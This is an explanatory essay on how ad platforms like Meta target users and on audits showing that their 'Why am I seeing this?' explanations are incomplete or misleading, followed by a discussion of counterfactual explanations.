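# Can one AI system faithfully explain how another targets a user?

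## How a platform aims an ad at one person

Social media platforms and search engines sell advertising space, and many use machine learning to decide which ad each person sees. Two people who open Instagram at the same moment in the same town can see quite different ads, and neither can directly see how the system chose them. Platforms do explain their choices, often behind a button beside the ad, but researchers who audited these explanations found them incomplete and sometimes misleading. This has led to interest in explanations from an AI system that the platform does not run. Such a system would try to work out why another system showed a particular user an ad or post, and tell the user.

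*Targeting* covers all the steps by which an ad or post reaches one person rather than another. The *target system* is the system whose choice needs explaining. An *outside explainer* is a model or tool, not run by the platform, that tries to explain why the target system showed something to a user. How hard this is depends on how the target system works. Facebook and Instagram are a good first case because their owner, Meta, has published the outline of its ad auction.

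### Inference, audience, auction

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri et al., 2018) divides Facebook ad targeting into three processes: the platform infers things about users, the advertiser selects an audience, and the platform matches ads to people.

Facebook had data on what people did on the site (likes, clicks, posts, profile details) and much of what they did elsewhere, since it could register a visit to any web page that carried its tracking pixel, like button or login. At the time it also used offline records from data brokers, such as loyalty-card data. An algorithm used this data to infer attributes that an advertiser could pick from a list, such as "Motherhood" or "New mover". Andreou and colleagues opened test accounts in ten countries and collected 1,420 distinct attributes. On the American list, 614 came from Facebook itself and about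 500 more from outside data companies.

*Audience selection* is the advertiser's stated choice of who may see the ad. The advertiser sets a location, an age range, a gender and a language, and can narrow the group with attributes from the list. Since 2012 advertisers have been able to upload email addresses or phone numbers and reach the matching accounts. The advertiser also sets a bid and a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible or obtaining "conversions", meaning purchases, app installations or other actions the advertiser wants. Meta's documents call this stage targeting, which causes some confusion because the advertiser's choice only determines who is eligible to see the ad.

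The platform uses its own prediction and auction to decide who within the permitted audience sees the ad, a process called *delivery optimisation*. Andreou and colleagues left this process out of their audit because its outcome depends on Facebook's algorithm, every competing advertiser and which users happen to be available. Excluding it was a sensible way to make the study feasible, but it meant the audit did not examine how the winning ad is chosen.

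Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how the company's system chooses which ad to show. When someone scrolling through a Meta app is about to reach an ad slot, the system gathers the ads whose audience includes that person and calculates a "total value" for each. It multiplies the amount the advertiser bids for a desired action by the *estimated action rate*, a machine-learning prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. The prediction is based on behaviour such as clicking ads, engaging with Pages and installing apps. The system also takes into account ad quality, which reflects whether people hide the ad and whether it shows signs of low quality such as sensationalised language. It then displays the ad with the highest total value.

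"Takes into account" is vague, but a paper by Meta's engineers fills the gap. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as a sum of an advertiser bid, defined as the money value of one showing of the ad, and a quality bid. Put together, the two documents give:

total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + quality

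The platform multiplies the bid by the chance of the action because the advertiser bids for an action, such as a purchase, while the auction sells a single showing of the ad, or *impression*. The bid per purchase times the chance of a purchase is what one impression is worth to the advertiser on average. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation for developers describes the same process from the buyer's side, with the advertiser stating what the outcome is worth and the system bidding on each impression for the advertiser, offering more when the ad is more likely to work.

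Suppose two advertisers both select adults in Germany, and the quality term is zero for both ads. Advertiser A bids 10 euros per response, and the platform predicts a 2% chance that this person responds, so A's ad is worth 0.20 euros. Advertiser B bids 5 euros, and the predicted chance is 5%, so B's ad is worth 0.25 euros and wins, even though B bid half as much. The explanation "the advertiser wanted adults in Germany" is true of both ads, so it doesn't explain why B's was shown. B won because its bid multiplied by its predicted response rate was higher than A's. The advertisers supplied the bids and the platform made the predictions, but the person looking at the ad sees none of these four numbers.

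Real auctions involve more factors. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) mentions a "pacing multiplier", which adjusts an ad's total value so that a campaign does not spend its whole budget in a few days. An ad can therefore lose a slot for budget reasons unrelated to the person who would have seen it.

The same multiplier has a second use that makes an ad harder to explain from outside. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with the people who have seen it, by gender and estimated race. Timmaraju and colleagues measure the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the impressions. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the impressions, the difference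 is 10 points for each gender and the gap is 10%, so moving a tenth of all impressions from men to women would close it. A controller then receives the direction of the gap and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's gender or race, and decides whether to raise the ad's bid in that auction. Meta deployed the system for housing ads to all its US users.

A woman might see an ad for a flat partly because the ad had so far reached too few women. That reason would not appear in a list of her interests, the advertiser did not ask for it, and she could not work it out from her own feed.

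### Advertisers choose less, the system chooses more

When advertisers picked their audiences from long lists of attributes, an explanation that repeated their picks at least described a real decision. Advertisers now make fewer of these choices. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) traces the change at Meta to several pressures. Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy reduced the data Meta received about people's activity elsewhere. Legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing ads, along with public concern about political ads, pushed Meta to restrict what advertisers could specify. Between 2022 and 2024, it removed thousands of categories from its advertising tools.

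In the same period Meta introduced Advantage+ audiences, a tool that finds people for an ad without requiring the advertiser to name any demographic group or interest. It uses past conversions, browsing behaviour and the ad interactions of other users whom the algorithm treats as similar. If a person sees an ad because similar people responded to it, an outside explainer with a perfect record of that person's own behaviour would still have only part of the reason.

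Meta's developer documentation shows how little an advertiser now needs to specify. The sample request in its *Ads and Commerce* pages contains a bid of 150 cents, a daily budget, and an audience of one country, the United States. According to a short trade note, The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta wanted advertisers to be able, by 2026, to supply just a business goal and a budget and leave the rest to AI.

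By late 2026, Meta used several large models to target ads. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers a 28 October announcement in which the company named three of them. Andromeda first finds candidate ads that might suit a user. GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, assesses each user's history of engagement with ads. GenRecs matches ads to users' preferences, including new ads with hardly any record of responses. Meta credited improvements in its ranking system with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

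The biggest change to GEM is in its structure. Meta used to run separate prediction systems for Facebook, Instagram and Reels, but has replaced them with one central model that learns from all three (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, drawing on a mid-October engineering post). Meta uses the central model to teach hundreds of smaller models, and these, not the central model, choose the ads in real time. The 18.9% in the headline is Meta's own figure, and Rijo points out that it comes with no baseline, period or method, so it is weak evidence of how much the predictions have improved. The structure matters more than the gain for explaining why a user sees an ad. An Instagram ad may be shown because of a pattern that the central model found in behaviour on Facebook, and the smaller model that chose the ad holds that pattern only as numerical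 weights, with no label such as "New mover".

Meta's AI also edits the content of ads, and under terms that took effect on 30 October, the advertiser alone is responsible for the edits, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. An explainer that infers the advertiser's intended audience from an ad's wording may therefore be relying on words the platform wrote.

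Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel was designed for a system in which advertisers specified the interests to target, and it has a section headed "Advertiser Choices". Castleman and Korolova suspect that the panel is out of date, because it is unclear how an interest could appear in that section if no advertiser specified it. In 2023 Meta added a section on the user's activity, which at least covers the relevant part of the process.

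### Ads in chatbots and posts in feeds

Ads have also moved into conversational AI. *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google was extending ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to ten more markets in late October 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, has tested sponsored follow-up questions. In The Keyword's example, someone asks for the best rain coat, and the service then suggests a question about discounted options from a particular brand.

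Here the user has just typed part of the explanation. A question about rain coats explains why the ad is for rain coats but not why it is for a particular brand, and The Keyword does not explain how Perplexity picks among sponsors who all sell them. Perplexity's method may or may not resemble Meta's formula, and it would be a mistake to assume that it does. Google's research arm has explored a stranger design, which the company had not pursued commercially, in which advertisers bid to influence the words that a language model generates. Under that design, the answer itself might lean somewhat towards whoever paid, leaving the user no separate ad to ask about.

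Ordinary posts reach people by yet another route. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a pipeline common to the big social media feeds. The platform selects posts the user might see, scores each one without any bidding, and then assembles the feed. The score combines predictions of what the user will do, such as liking, commenting or watching to the end. Platforms use these predictions as proxies because they rarely ask people directly whether they enjoyed a post. YouTube, for instance, combines a prediction of how long someone will watch a video with an estimate of how much they will value it. Facebook's ranking also counts the engagement expected from other people if the user shares the post, so the likely reactions of a user's friends can raise a post's rank.

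Ads enter this pipeline at the assembly stage, without going through the scoring. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* page states that the AI that ranks posts from a user's connections does not power the ads among them. An explainer that learned to predict the order of a friend's posts would therefore learn little about the ads between them. Some posts also appear in a feed for reasons other than a prediction about the user. Leaked TikTok documents cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute describe "heating", in which the company boosts chosen videos until they reach a certain number of views.

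### What an explanation would have to get right

An explanation is *faithful* if it states the factors that actually produced the choice. Giving a plausible explanation is much easier. Someone who looked at bicycles yesterday and sees a bicycle ad today will readily accept "because you looked at bicycles". The system may have used that visit, or it may have relied on the person's age and the time of year. Both explanations are equally plausible, and the person can't tell from the ad which one is true.

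A *complete* explanation includes every factor used. "The advertiser wanted adults in Germany" is accurate about ad B but badly incomplete. A *misleading* explanation, in the sense of the 2018 audit, makes firm statements that are true but also names a possible reason that was not used. "The advertiser wants to reach adults in Germany, and may be interested in people who like cycling" would be misleading if the advertiser had never selected cycling. The word "may" keeps the sentence from being false, but the reader still gets the wrong idea.

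How complete an explanation should be depends on who is asking for it. Andreou and colleagues don't define a good explanation in general, because a regulator checking for discrimination might need every attribute the advertiser used, while the same list could overwhelm a curious user. That seems right, but it only justifies making explanations shorter. A short explanation can serve the curious user well if it names what mattered most, which in the auction above was not the country.

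An outside explainer usually has only *black-box access*, meaning it sees the target system's inputs and outputs but not its weights, code or logs. With ads, it may not even see all the inputs, because these include rival bids that users never see. The output is a single winning ad, so someone with only a browser and an account sees ad B and can't know that ad A also competed. Legal disclosure requirements can make more of this information available.

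"Why am I seeing this?" also combines three questions: what the platform inferred about the person, what the advertiser asked for, and why this ad won the slot. Evidence on one does not settle the others. Suppose a settings page shows that the platform has correctly labelled a user a "New mover". This does not show that B's advertiser wanted new movers (in the example, it wanted all adults in Germany) or that the label raised the predicted response to B. A copy of the advertiser's instructions would show the audience and the bid, but not what the platform had inferred about any one member of that audience. Even the full auction record, with 0.25 against 0.20, would not show which parts of the person's history, or of other people's, had led the system to predict 5% for one ad and 2% for the other.

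## Audits of platforms' own explanations

Researchers can test a platform's explanations by buying an ad and choosing its audience themselves. If one of their volunteers sees the ad, they can check the platform's explanation against the audience they chose. The reason they set beforehand is called a *planted truth*. Buying an ad does not reveal which other ads competed for the slot, so this method can test an explanation of the advertiser's request but not of the auction.

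### Buying ads to test Facebook

Andreou and colleagues based their 2018 audit on this method. They wrote a Chrome extension that recorded each ad a person saw on Facebook and the text behind its "Why am I seeing this?" button, and recruited 35 users, mostly through co-workers and families. The extension collected 26,173 ads. The accompanying explanations showed what Facebook usually wrote but not whether it was true, since only the advertisers knew which audiences they had selected. So the researchers also ran 135 ad campaigns of their own.

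The researchers took several steps to get their ads to a few particular people. For most campaigns they bid 25 euros per thousand impressions, when Facebook typically suggested 7 or 8. They asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible rather than those most likely to click, and they aimed many ads at the city of about 150,000 people where most of the volunteers lived. In some campaigns they uploaded a list of contact details, such as public American voter records or French mobile numbers, and added the volunteers to it, because campaigns with audiences under 20 people often failed. The ads were bland suggestions to take a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and from these the researchers collected 254 explanations shown to 14 people.

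The audit's fourteen participants were acquaintances of the researchers, not a representative sample of Facebook's users. This doesn't matter for much of the audit, because one counterexample is enough to prove that Facebook's explanations are not always complete. But the small numbers weaken any claim about how often something happened, or about the rule Facebook followed when it picked a reason.

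Facebook's explanations usually had two parts. The opening sentence gave a firm reason, for example that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The next sentence began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and gave an age range, a gender and a location. About three-quarters of the explanations had both parts. Andreou and colleagues defined the properties they tested with this split in mind:

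- An explanation is *correct* if the advertiser used every attribute in it, firm or hedged.
- It is *incorrect* if the advertiser did not use one of the firm attributes. An error only in the hedged part makes it misleading instead.
- Completeness covers only what the advertiser specified, and only the parts that apply to the user.
- Explanations are *consistent* if two users who match the same attributes receive the same explanation.
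- They are *deterministic* if the same user always receives the same explanation for ads with the same audience settings.

The researchers used an audience of people interested in both video games and photography. A complete explanation would name both interests, but Facebook named only video games, so its explanation was true but incomplete. The explanation would also be misleading if it added that the advertiser may want to reach people who live in Saarbrücken when the advertiser had set no location. Facebook would fail the consistency test if a second user with both interests saw "photography" as the reason, and the determinism test if the first user saw "video games" on Monday and "photography" on Friday.

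Facebook's explanations did worst on completeness. The researchers ran 51 campaigns that targeted two attributes and 28 that targeted three. Every user who saw the ads had all the targeted attributes, but Facebook's explanations never named more than one. The explanations for 26,173 ads from other advertisers also never gave more than one definite attribute.

In 23 campaigns that combined two attributes of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook named the more common one in all 52 explanations. It was therefore naming the condition that narrowed the audience less. At the time, for example, 915 million users had the video games interest and 659 million had photography. The order in which the advertiser entered the attributes made no difference in the four campaigns that tested it.

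When the types differed, Facebook put demographic attributes first, then interests, then uploaded contact lists, then behaviours. Thirty-six campaigns compared interests with contact lists, but only four compared contact lists with behaviours, so the order of the last two is less well supported. The ranking fits an example in The Conversation's *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, in which an advertiser reaches someone through a phone number or email address and Facebook explains the ad by saying that the person likes Facebook.

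An advertiser who knew these rules could hide that an ad targeted a sensitive interest by also targeting a very common one, or any demographic attribute. Exclusions were even easier to hide. Facebook let advertisers exclude anyone with a given attribute, but in three campaigns that did this, no explanation mentioned it. An outside explainer trained to reproduce Facebook's text would learn to omit the same information.

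To test correctness, the researchers ran 65 campaigns that set no location. Every explanation still gave a location as a possible reason, and it was always where the user was at the time. The explanations were therefore all misleading, though none was incorrect.

Facebook did much better on consistency. When a campaign reached several volunteers, their explanations nearly always matched, and the four exceptions came from users who had different attributes. Determinism was slightly weaker, since the explanation changed for 3% of the 12,144 ads that the same user saw more than once. In just over half of those cases, only the location changed. These are good scores, but they don't show that the explanations are complete, because a system that always left out the rarer attribute would also be perfectly consistent.

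Facebook's explanations always omitted two kinds of information. When an advertiser used an attribute from a data broker, such as a person's income level, Facebook named the broker but not the attribute. The researchers confirmed this with three campaigns that used data from the broker Acxiom. When an advertiser used a contact list, Facebook told users they were on it, but not whether the advertiser had supplied their email address or phone number.

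### The Ad Preferences page

Facebook's Ad Preferences settings page also listed what the company had inferred about each user, whereas the button beside an ad explained why the user saw that ad. Andreou and colleagues therefore tested the page separately, reading each volunteer's page daily over five months.

Facebook's lists of user attributes ranged from 4 attributes to 893, with a median of 153. On an average day, about 4% of a user's attributes appeared or disappeared, and Facebook gave users no history of these changes. It did give reasons for interests, but 97% of the 9,929 reasons were vague. Typically, Facebook said that an interest came from liking a related page but didn't name the page, so a user who wanted to undo the inference could not tell which like to withdraw.

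The researchers found 205 attributes, across 24 users, that appeared in explanations of ads but never on the same user's page. Some might have been added and removed between two daily readings. To rule this out for attributes from data brokers, the researchers bought ads targeting six of them. Two of the campaigns reached a volunteer with an explanation that named the broker, yet no broker attribute appeared on any volunteer's page. Advertisers could therefore target people using information that Facebook did not show those people.

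They also ran a small check of whether the stated reasons were correct. They opened a new account and used it only to like 22 pages about television and American politics. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed all of them to liked pages, which was right, since the account had no other history. However, "you liked a page related to this" is so vague that it could hardly have been wrong.

### How Facebook changed its explanations

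After the audit came out, Facebook dealt with the broker problem by no longer letting advertisers use broker data for targeting, according to Quartz.

In July 2019 Facebook's ad explanation tool began to list more reasons. Thulasi (2019), a Facebook product manager, wrote in *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* that the tool had previously highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons" and would now give more detail about the interests and categories behind an ad. If Facebook was picking the most common attribute, as the audit suggests, the earlier reasons were not necessarily the most relevant. MarTech reported that the Ad Preferences page would also now name the business that first uploaded a list containing the user's details, along with any advertiser that had used the list to show the user an ad in the past 90 days.

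The activity section that Meta added in its February 2023 redesign lists topics that summarise what a user did on and off Meta's services, such as liking a post or using a sports website. The redesign reached Instagram's main feed in October 2023, Stories in May 2024 and Reels in April 2025. Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, described the listed activity as activity that "may inform" the machine-learning models that deliver ads. As in the older explanations, the word "may" leaves open whether a listed topic affected the particular ad.

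*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of these changes in 38,011 Facebook explanations that volunteers in Germany collected between September 2017 and March 2025. The early explanations were specific, with age ranges, places and interests. After 2019, Facebook covered more kinds of behaviour but became less clear about where its data came from. Since 2023, it has separated the advertiser's choices from the platform's inferences, which helps a user see who decided what. In the same redesign, it removed specific details such as employer or education and stopped stating where the data came from.

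In June 2026 Meta began rolling out its latest addition, an "About this ad" panel, which sits in the same menu as the older tool but doesn't address why a user sees an ad. According to an update to Pavón's *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (2025), the panel will label ads that AI tools created or edited and, where the information is available, show who paid for them.

### Generic reasons for local ads

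Castleman and Korolova tested Facebook's explanations in early 2024, after the 2023 redesign and the arrival of Advantage+ audiences. They recruited 201 Facebook users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected 3,868 ads in three rounds about a week apart. They didn't know the ads' targeting settings because they hadn't bought the ads, so they looked for mismatches between each ad and its explanation.

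Their clearest case was the local ad, which they defined as an ad for something available only in a particular area. It might name a town, offer a local service such as health care, or give a local phone number. They expected the explanation of such an ad to mention either a local area or something the person had done, but 67% of the explanations gave only an age range, a gender, a language or the whole of the United States as the location. Another 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned some activity.

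This could have happened in two ways. A dental clinic may have told Facebook to show its ad only within 20 miles, and Facebook left that out of its explanation. Or the clinic may have selected the whole United States and relied on Meta's system to find people nearby. In that case, "people in the United States" accurately describes what the advertiser asked for, but a particular person saw the ad because of delivery optimisation. Castleman and Korolova favour the second possibility, with Advantage+ as the likely tool, but say they could not reliably tell because Meta does not disclose which ads use it. A tester could distinguish the two by buying one local ad with a local audience and another with an automated one.

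Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024), in *The affordances and limits of automated user-level explanation in Meta's advertising system*, compared the explanations Meta gives users with its audience-building tools, using their own walkthroughs and ads from the Australian Ad Observatory. They found that the explanations did not always match how Meta sells those tools or how advertisers use them.

### The "See less" test

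Facebook also lets people mark an ad topic "See less". Facebook promised on its help page that they would then get fewer ads on the topic and that advertisers could not target them by an interest in it, but warned that some related ads might still appear. If the control works, users can act on an explanation they dislike.

Castleman and Korolova assigned each participant one of two topics, Parenting or Body Weight Control. They asked a random half of each group to mark their topic "See less" in the second round, and 46 people did so for Parenting and 28 for Body Weight Control. They then scored every ad as related to the topic (1), somewhat related (0.5) or unrelated (0), and averaged the scores for each person. The table gives the group averages as percentages.

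| Topic and group | Before | Second round | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0 | 12.3 | 19.1 |
| Body Weight Control, "See less" | 3.8 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Body Weight Control, no change | 2.9 | 12.0 | 16.1 |

The researchers compared how much each person's share had changed from the first round to the last, and found no significant difference between those who used the control and those who didn't. Before correction for multiple tests, the p-values were 0.23 for Parenting and 0.13 for Body Weight Control, both above the researchers' threshold of 0.10. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the control did nothing.

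Castleman and Korolova's data are not enough to support their conclusion that the control is ineffective. In both topics, the people who used "See less" fared better than the others, by about 8 percentage points for Parenting and 6 for Body Weight Control. These differences are in the direction Facebook promised, but each person contributed only seven or eight ads per round, so a single related ad could move someone's score by 14 points. With so much noise and so few people, the researchers could not tell a useless button from a modestly useful one. They can rule out that "See less" makes a topic disappear, since a week later related ads still made up 14% of the ads in one group and 11% in the other.

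Many participants had seen no ads on their topic, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers or Noom, which report visits to Meta. This probably explains why the share of weight-control ads rose in both groups. It also means the study tested whether "See less" outweighs recent browsing, which is a fair test but a harder one than reducing ads for someone who has lost interest in the topic.

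One comparison did reach the researchers' threshold. Among people who marked Parenting, women aged 25 to 45 saw a smaller reduction than everyone else (p = 0.02, or 0.085 after correction). If Meta's system predicts that women of this age will respond to ads for nappies, that prediction may count for more than the user's request. But the comparison splits just 46 people into two groups, and there was no such difference for Body Weight Control. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok's "Not interested" button has an effect, but that the topic often comes back once an account stops signalling disinterest.

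The explanations were little help to people who had asked for fewer ads and still got them. Castleman and Korolova examined 222 final-round ads on the two topics, and most came with only generic reasons.

### Precise wording on Facebook, vague wording on YouTube

Benzaamia and colleagues also compared four platforms, using 3,500 explanations from each. They classed 98.6% of the statements in Facebook's explanations as precise. This differs from the finding that two-thirds of local ads carried generic reasons because the two studies used different definitions, neither of which measures whether an explanation is faithful. Benzaamia and colleagues called an explanation precise if it gave a value, so "aged 18–24 and located in Germany" counted. Castleman and Korolova would call the same sort of sentence generic because it applies to millions of people.

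YouTube did badly even by the easier standard, with 98.9% of its statements classed as broad, such as "Your activity". To test whether it also omitted reasons, the researchers created four new profiles: one logged out, one with ad personalisation turned off, one with search history turned off, and one with both settings turned on. They ran the same 60 searches on each, such as "Rent a car", and found 11 ads that appeared on all four. YouTube gave "Search Terms" as a reason to the profile with both settings on, but gave the other three only the time of day and their general location.

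The researchers did not place these 11 ads, so they inferred that the searches had triggered them. The inference is reasonable because the same ads followed the same searches on accounts with no earlier activity. YouTube may have had an innocent reason for the omission, because the tool that writes explanations may have no stored search to cite if a user turns off search history. Even so, users who had tried to limit how Google used their data got incomplete explanations.

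In a separate test, the team set the targeting themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation would include. They bought a YouTube campaign, selected only a location, France, and let Google optimise the delivery. Google's public record of the ad then listed demographic and contextual criteria as the advertiser's choices. Google's system may well have used those criteria, but the advertiser had not chosen them, so this error is the opposite of Facebook's omissions.

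### Comments that an account never made

TikTok offers a similar tool for ordinary videos, called "Why this video?". TikTok announced it as a way to help people understand why a particular video had been recommended to them (quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*). *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested the tool with *sock puppets*, automated accounts run by the researchers' own program, so all their behaviour was known. Some accounts only watched videos, while others liked, shared or followed. The researchers then compared TikTok's reasons with what each account had done.

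One account had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it, the explanation was "You commented on similar videos".

TikTok's invented comments are a worse error than Facebook's invented locations. Social Media Today noted that TikTok introduces its reasons with the words "may include", so the company could argue that it never claimed the comments had caused anything. But that wording hedges only whether a comment influenced the recommendation, not whether the comment existed.

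Researchers learn less from a sock puppet account than from a planted ad, because they know the account's whole history but not why TikTok chose a video. They can therefore refute an explanation but rarely confirm one. Mousavi and colleagues found that TikTok's explanations always included a reason unrelated to the user's behaviour, such as "This video is popular in your country". That may often be true, but researchers can't tell from the account's history whether it affected TikTok's choice.

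A bot's actions may also not affect a recommender in the way auditors assume. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated older TikTok experiments in early 2025 and obtained their bots' records from TikTok under European data protection law. The records suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. This would seriously undermine an audit that faulted TikTok for overlooking a like. The explanation about comments would still be wrong, because it cited an action that never happened. Mosnar and colleagues also found that results on TikTok go out of date quickly. They did not repeat the test of explanations, so the 34% may no longer hold.

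### Error or concealment

None of these researchers could inspect the software that writes the explanations, so the causes can only be inferred. The simplest possible cause is a template, a standard sentence with gaps that software fills in. This fits Facebook's explanations well, because the location they gave was always the user's own, as if the software had inserted it whenever the advertiser left the field empty. Andreou and colleagues did not think Facebook was misleading people on purpose, and the company told Quartz that it was working on a fix. TikTok's line about comments could also come from a template if one phrase covers several kinds of engagement, though no one outside TikTok has shown this.

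Facebook defended the word "may" by saying that people might see an ad for reasons other than the advertiser's selections, such as Facebook's own algorithm. This defence is sound in general but doesn't match what Facebook wrote, which was that the *advertiser* might want to reach people in Saarbrücken. Facebook did not mention the algorithm there.

Brevity accounts for some of the omissions. Matt Hural, a Facebook product manager, told Quartz that in the company's tests people "prefer a few reasons why an ad was delivered", so that they can adjust their settings. Alan Mislove, one of the auditors, agreed that writing an explanation is not trivial, but pointed out that Facebook clearly had the missing information. Facebook also had no settled standard to follow. *The Pursuit of Transparency and Control* (Wilkinson, Namara and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and found significant inconsistencies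 over how platforms should explain ads. But while a preference for short answers explains why Facebook gave only one reason, it doesn't explain why Facebook chose the most common one, which told users the least.

Since 2023, a mismatch between models has become another likely cause of unfaithful explanations. Castleman and Korolova say the models that produce the "Your activity" section of Meta's explanations are similar to the ones that inform ad delivery. Similar models can disagree, so an explanation from one may not describe a choice by the other. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on the tool at Meta, describe the difficulties of building it in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (2023). The ad models use very complex inputs and make connections that people don't find intuitive. The system chains several models together, and the explanation has to appear within one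 or two seconds, while the person is still looking at the ad. Under these conditions, even an honest engineering team would probably produce only an approximate explanation.

The evidence for concealment is strongest for data brokers. A Facebook representative said the company deliberately left broker attributes off the Ad Preferences page because Facebook had not collected that data itself. Platforms also have a motive to withhold more widely, since they may regard their methods as trade secrets, and they may lose little by giving empty explanations. Andreou and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment, the "Copy Machine" study, in which people trusted explanations with no real content almost as much as meaningful ones.

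The ranking of attribute types is harder to judge. Facebook put behaviours last, and earlier research had found that people often consider behaviours more sensitive than demographic facts, so the ranking tended to hide the more sensitive reason. Facebook might have chosen this order to avoid unsettling its users, or a programmer might have ordered the four types without much thought. In response to the concern that advertisers could exploit such rules, Facebook said that it reviews every ad before it runs. That might catch a discriminatory ad, but it would not make Facebook's explanation more complete.

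More planted ads that paired a common but sensitive interest with a rarer, harmless one could have helped distinguish between these possibilities. A rule based only on how common an interest is would display the sensitive one, while a rule meant to spare the user or the advertiser embarrassment would display the harmless one. Andreou and colleagues report no such test.

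## Counterfactual and surrogate explanations

An outside explainer cannot rely on the platform's own account, so it has to work from the target system's behaviour. Researchers have two main ways to do this without reading the system's code or weights. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change would have led to a different outcome. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the target system and then interpret in its place. Both methods suit a model that researchers can run as often as they need, but they cannot run an ad auction this way.

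### The smallest change that alters the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. An applicant who is told this learns that income mattered without learning how the bank's model works. In general, a counterfactual explanation is a statement that the system would have returned a different score if certain variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same.

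To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f is the model and y′ is the outcome the person would have preferred. The first term is the squared gap between y′ and the model's output for the altered data, so it is zero when the model outputs y′. The second term is the distance between the altered and real data, and it keeps the change small. λ weights the first term relative to the second, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

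The distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. Dividing this way puts pounds of income and years of employment on the same scale. Summing absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Ordinary squared distance produced a counterfactual in which the student was white, with a grade average of 5.3 (outside the normal range) and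 an exam score of 28.9. With the distance described above, the student was white with an exam score of 33.5 and the same grade average.

Both answers show that the network used race. For a white student, however, the same method changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, "you would not have seen this ad if you hadn't visited a cycling website" may be true even if the system also used the person's gender.

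The paper's title describes the position of the person who receives the explanation. Whoever computes the explanation needs more access, because the search uses gradients computed from the model's weights. These gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. An explainer with only black-box access would have to look for x′ by trial and error.

### Several true explanations of one ad

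In the earlier auction, advertiser A bid 10 euros with a predicted response of 2%, and advertiser B won by bidding 5 euros with a predicted response of 5%. B would have lost if its predicted response had been below 4%, because 5 × 4% equals the 0.20 euros that A's ad was worth. B would also have lost if A had bid more than 12.50 euros, because 12.50 × 2% equals the 0.25 euros that B's ad was worth. Both statements are true, but only the first concerns the user, who can observe neither B's predicted response nor A's bid.

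A bid from B of less than 4 euros or a predicted response to A of more than 2.5% would each also have been enough. Which of the four changes is smallest depends on how euros compare with percentage points. The table gives the size of each change, using Wachter and colleagues' measure, in two invented markets. In market 1, the median absolute deviation is 5 euros for bids and 0.5 percentage points for predictions. In market 2, it is 0.5 euros for bids and 2 percentage points for predictions.

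| What changes | From | To | Distance in market 1 | Distance in market 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's bid | 5 euros | 4 euros | 0.2 | 2 |
| A's bid | 10 euros | 12.50 euros | 0.5 | 5 |
| Predicted response to B | 5% | 4% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predicted response to A | 2% | 2.5% | 1 | 0.25 |

The auction is the same in both markets, but the nearest counterfactual differs. In market 1, it is about B's bid and has nothing to do with the user. In market 2, the user would have seen A's ad if the system had expected slightly more interest in it.

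The formula doesn't determine which true explanation to give, because that depends on what the explanation is for. Advertiser A would want to know about the 12.50 euros. A user who dislikes B's ad would want to know what kept the predicted response above 4%, and a regulator might ask whether gender kept it there.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) finds the same conflict in lending. American credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, which may be things the applicant cannot change. A counterfactual explanation usually cites whatever is easiest to change, so it can hide that a decision depended largely on a fixed characteristic.

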